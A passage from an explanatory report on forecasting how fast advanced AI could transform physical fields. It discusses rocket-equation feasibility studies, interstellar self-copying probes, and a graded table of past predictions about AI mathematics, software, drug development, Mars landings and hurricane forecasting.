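change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket has to weigh 8.5 times as much at the start as at the end. With gunpowder, at a generous 2 kilometres a second, the ratio is 110, which is impractical. Another successful forecast came from Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed about 19 years early that three satellites, each fixed above a point on the equator, could relay radio and telephone signals around the world.

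Denain and Ho admit that they selected these examples, and that a list of all the failed attempts might look much worse. The examples also support only part of the proposal. Tsiolkovsky's equation shows that a rocket can work, but not when someone will build it. Clarke guessed in early 1945 that his satellites were perhaps half a century away, so he was right about the design but wrong about the date by about 30 years. Denain and Ho defend the method as a way to show that a path exists, rather than exactly when the technology will arrive, but the last step of their proposal requires a time estimate.

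The remaining objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho reply that this isn't necessary, because if a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A finding that expert-level AIs would fail wouldn't show what smarter ones could do, but Denain and Ho think it would still identify which capabilities people should be arguing about.

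### A probe for every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013) is a striking example of exploratory engineering. They wanted to know why we see no aliens, and argued that a civilisation like ours could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach using few of its resources. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and to automate any task they can perform. A one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree, so they settled on a 30-gram machine that can copy itself.

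Most of a probe's launch mass is fuel for slowing down at the other end. Close to the speed of light, Tsiolkovsky's equation becomes:

launch mass ÷ final mass = exp(artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c))

Here v is the speed the probe has to lose, u is the effective exhaust speed and c is the speed of light. The table gives their three main designs. The last column shows how long the launches would use all the power from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

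| Fuel for slowing down | Speed | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Sun's energy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The exponential in the rocket equation makes the results sensitive to the assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the fission rocket extracts 90% of the theoretical energy, and call this perhaps their least conservative assumption. At 45%, the launch mass would rise about 300-fold, to more than 9,000 tonnes.

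One proposal is to build solar collectors in space by taking apart the planet Mercury. The first collectors would power the mining for more, and the planet would be gone in an estimated 31 years. A collector would take only about three days to collect as much energy as was spent making it, so energy is not the main limit on speed. The 31-year estimate is based on the assumption that turning rock into a working collector takes five years, which allows a little over six rounds of construction. If robots could do it in one year, the whole job would take eight or nine years.

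Heat could greatly slow the dismantling of Mercury. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, most of the planet is taken apart in the last four years, and nine-tenths of the energy goes to processing and waste. If all of that became heat at the planet's surface, the surface would have to be more than twice as hot as the Sun's to radiate it away. At a more practical 1,000 kelvin, cooling would stretch the job to more than 100,000 years, unless most of the processing happened in space or the miners built enormous radiators. That delay hardly matters in their paper, which is about aliens, but it matters a great deal for a forecast about the decades after AGI. One of the two has since said he prefers much lighter collectors, for which the largest asteroids would provide enough material.

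According to Denain and Ho, the study shows that humanity could begin this project within decades. But those decades start when self-copying machines and sufficiently good AI exist, which Armstrong and Sandberg expected only "over the next few millennia". They wrote that showing a device fits the laws of physics is easy, but estimating when anyone could build it is much harder.

Cotra's claim requires only one spacecraft, which is a far smaller project. Launching a 5-kilogram probe at 99% of light speed, with half the energy wasted, would take about three days' worth of the world's present energy use. The equipment would be the harder part. A magnetic gun that accelerated the probe at a million times Earth's gravity would have to be about 56 million kilometres long, more than a third of the distance to the Sun. Lasers or particle beams could avoid the long barrel but would have to stay focused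 on a tiny target over a similar distance. The probe would also carry roughly two kilograms of antimatter, and physicists have made only billionths of a gram.

A superhuman AI might find a better design, but to get a working craft in a year or two, it would also have to build industries that don't exist yet. Nobody could test the whole mission quickly either. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so at 99% of light speed the probe would take 4.3 years to arrive, and its first report would take another 4.2 years to come back.

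### Would anyone want to live there?

The science journalist Adam Becker doubts that people will settle space at all. In *More Everything Forever*, which Falk sums up in *Book Review*, Becker argues that Mars has too much radiation, too little gravity, no air and poisonous soil. Few people want to spend long even in Antarctica, which he considers a paradise compared with Mars. He also thinks that billionaires who talk of a backup planet are avoiding their responsibility for this one.

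These objections apply to living on Mars and have little bearing on whether a crew could land there or a probe could reach another star. Robots could remove some of the obstacles by building shelters under the soil before anyone arrived, but they could not change the gravity, which is about 38% of Earth's. Nobody knows whether a child could grow up healthy in it, and finding out would take nearly 20 years from the first birth.

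## Where past predictions fell short and where they ran ahead

Most forecasts of spillover concern the 2030s or later, but some older predictions about AI, new medicines and Mars can already be checked. AI has improved faster at mathematics and programming than most forecasters expected, while promoters of new medicines and Mars landings have missed several of the dates they gave.

Much of the record for AI itself comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. For medicine, BioPharma Boardroom's *CPHI Annual Report predicts AI to transform all processes in drug development* (2023) describes a survey of 250 drug companies by the industry trade fair organizer CPHI. Demis Hassabis also gave a date for the first human trial at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company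 he founded within Google's parent, Alphabet. The Mars dates come from Elon Musk's talks and interviews.

| Field | Forecaster and date | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 (median) | Solved in September 2026 |
| Mathematics | Expert panel, August to September 2025 | 10% chance by 2027, and 20% by 2030, that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Two solved with AI |
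| Mathematics test | Todd, August 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Software tasks | Expert panel, April to May 2026 | AI completes 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.1-hour tasks by May 2026 |
| Medicine | 20% of CPHI's respondents, September 2023 | The FDA approves a fully AI-developed drug by September 2025 | No full approval |
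| Medicine | 62% of CPHI's respondents, September 2023 | The same by September 2028 | Not yet due |
| Medicine | Hassabis, January 2025 | Isomorphic has a drug in human trials by the end of 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Mars | Musk, June 2016 | A crew leaves in 2024 and lands in 2025 | No crew has left |
| Mars | Musk, September 2017 | Two cargo ships land in 2022 | No Starship has left for Mars |
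| Mars | Musk, December 2020 | People land around 2026 | Starship is missing the 2026 launch window |

### Mathematics and software

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions, each with a $1 million reward from the Clay Mathematics Institute. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel disagreed widely about whether AI would solve another by 2030. A quarter of the experts gave it at least an even chance, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Optimists cited Google DeepMind's statement that it was close to solving one. Many pessimists thought a solution would need new concepts that current AI could not produce.

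In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Millennium problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. Superforecasters had put a 10% chance on another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis would come in 2050.

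Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so the two solutions don't prove that the panel's forecast was poor. But other forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and the AI researchers' median was 28 years too late. Metaculus forecasters did somewhat better. In November 2025, the 230 people who answered the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38%.

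Official recognition can come years after a discovery, even in mathematics, so some of the panel's low figures may have been forecasts of when a prize would be awarded rather than of what AI could do. Many pessimists pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which rules out a prize by 2027. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge, because it wrote its rules before AI could do such work. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035.

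Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He put too much weight on the chance that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow down again. He also assumed that test scores rise by equal steps. Early in a test's life, scores tend to multiply instead, so going from 2% to 4% is as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%.

The panel's forecast for software tasks was nearly out of date before the survey closed. METR measures the longest task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey ended, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. METR published a new version of the measure in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent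 models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that pace, the 80% figure would have passed eight hours in October 2026, a level the median expert had expected in 2030.

Forecasters did better on some other questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median survey forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

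### Missed dates in medicine and spaceflight

Four-fifths of CPHI's respondents did not expect an approval within two years, so the drug industry as a whole was not wrong. The typical respondent expected one between 2025 and 2028. That may still happen, because the FDA is due to decide on the psoriasis pill zasocitinib in early 2027, though few people would call the pill fully AI-developed.

The survey's forecast that companies would use AI to discover or develop 52% of the drugs approved in 2030 also looks out of reach. At about 50 approvals a year, that means 26 drugs. Only eight AI-assisted drugs had completed Phase II by December 2025, and Phase III and review together take about four and a half years on average. The forecast could come true only under a very loose definition, for example if using AI to find trial patients counted as developing a drug with AI.

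Isomorphic Labs still had no drug in trials a year after Hassabis gave his date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*. A lack of money can't explain this, since the company had raised $600 million in March 2025. Its president, Max Jaderberg, called the encounter with real laboratory work "humbling". Other companies did run short of money. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* that investors made more than 40 deals with AI drug companies in 2021, worth about $1.8 billion, but fewer than 20 by September 2025, worth about half as much. An analyst in the article blamed high interest rates. A company can therefore miss its date for reasons that have little to do with its AI.

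In 2016 Musk expected people to land on Mars in 2025. In March 2025 he said that 2029 was possible and 2031 more likely, so his predicted date moved back by four to six years over almost nine years. These dates are poor evidence about AI, because Musk based them on how fast engineers could build and test a new rocket. They are better evidence of how badly people estimate the time needed for test flights and launch windows.

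### Hurricane forecasting

AI can also help quickly in fields that deal with the physical world. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and now ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, so people in a storm's path can get equally good warnings a day sooner. In the 2026 season through 6 September, its forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the center's official ones, and its forecasts of their strength were about as good, according to Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

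One reason is that weather agencies have decades of detailed atmospheric data, and DeepMind could also train its model on nearly 5,000 past storms.

The other reason is that forecasts are easy to check. Satellites and aircraft show where a storm has gone, so forecasters can check a five-day forecast after five days, and they get new results every day of an active season. Developers can also test a model on past storms by leaving recent seasons out of its training, but there is no such record for a new molecule that no patient has ever taken.

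The center could also run the model beside its older ones and leave the final forecast to people, so trying it carried little risk. And the model only has to predict the storm, whereas a drug has to change what happens in the body. Whether better forecasts save lives depends on whether people leave in time.

### Does AI help soonest where results are cheap to check?

In hurricane forecasting, as in mathematics and programming, people can soon find out whether an answer is right. This should matter because companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the successful ones shape its later behaviour. This works well in code and mathematics, where a computer can judge each attempt, and is harder where success is vague or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*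 (2026). People can also use an answer that is easy to check without having to trust the AI that produced it.

The Riemann hypothesis offers a clear comparison between checking a proof by computer and checking one by hand. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that specialists confirmed it the next day. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI, and they are still reading it. However, the computer check doesn't explain Alpöge's proof, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it.

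*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's older tasks had clear criteria that a computer could score, and that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

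Other evidence fits less well with the idea that AI advances fastest where its work is easy to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Engineers can test such code by running it, so something other than difficulty in checking must have made those tasks hard. Radiology also fits poorly. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. Hospitals have huge archives of scans with known diagnoses, which make it fairly easy to check an AI's readings, yet they still employ radiologists. Easy checking may speed up AI's progress without leading institutions to adopt it.

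Any measure of how hard a result is to check should also count the effort of producing it. Anyone can see whether a spacecraft has landed on Mars, but each attempt takes a rocket and a launch window.

The hypothesis is hard to test because fields where results are easy to check usually have other advantages. Hurricane forecasting has plenty of data, needs no new equipment and doesn't need a regulator's approval for each new model, any of which could explain its speed. Robotic laboratories come closest to separating these factors, since the work is physical but a result can arrive within a day. The evidence from them is mixed. The protein experiment at Ginkgo Bioworks beat the best published cost but still took six months.

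### A small sample, chosen by hand

The table has only ten rows, several from the same forecasters, and a different choice of predictions would give a different result. The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Five had come due by September, and only one was correct, a forecast of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were about AI in general rather than a slow-moving field, including a forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

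The forecasts also came from different kinds of people. Those that were too cautious about mathematics and software came mostly from researchers and professional forecasters, while those that were too hopeful about drugs and Mars came from company leaders and people in the industry, who gain from optimism. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic as well, since what they expected within six months took six to 18. Musk forecast in 2016 that people would land on Mars within nine years. If the first landing happens in 2044, as Metaculus forecasters expected in late 2025, it will have taken about 28. That is about three times as long as he forecast, and the AI leaders' predictions took up to three times as long, so leaders in the two fields may be equally overconfident and differ mainly in how long their projects take.

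Forecasts with distant dates add a further bias, because events can already show that a forecast for 2054 was too cautious but not that it was too hopeful. It will be years before anyone can tell whether the expert panel's forecast for sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2040 was too hopeful. In slow fields, only forecasts with early dates can be judged so far, and these are the most likely to have been too hopeful.

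### A delay or a different rule

Progress in the slow fields may only be delayed. Rentosertib entered human trials in 2021, so its progress is weak evidence about the AI of 2026. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off the average time to discover a drug, but that companies can't skip human safety trials. On this view, Hassabis got the direction right but expected the change too soon. A drug designed with 2026 tools would reach patients in the mid-2030s, and approvals should rise from then on.

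It is also possible that better AI affects slow fields differently. In software, a computer both does the work and checks it, so better AI keeps producing better results. In medicine, treatments have to be tested in patients, and AI has hardly changed how long that takes. Saving five years of discovery would then make each medicine arrive earlier, but still better AI would add little unless it also chose targets that worked more often. Trials have grown longer while AI has improved, which fits this view.

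The gap between what AI can do in tests and what a field gets from it should stay about as long as it is now if slow fields only lag, and widen if they follow a different rule. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is already widening in software. He compares METR's tests, and the forecasts built on them, with OpenAI's measurements of its own researchers' messier tasks. He finds that the length of real tasks agents could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. By October, agents in METR's tests could handle tasks a work week long, while OpenAI's figures show agents completing 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, and success on the two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled.

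Medicine has no comparable monthly record, but Phase II results will eventually help show whether its long pipeline explains why it has gained so little from AI. At average speeds, a drug that enters trials in early 2027 will finish Phase II about four years later. If drugs whose targets recent AI chose then pass much more often than the industry's 36%, the delay will look like the better explanation. If they fail as often as other drugs, the delay will no longer be enough to explain the small gains.
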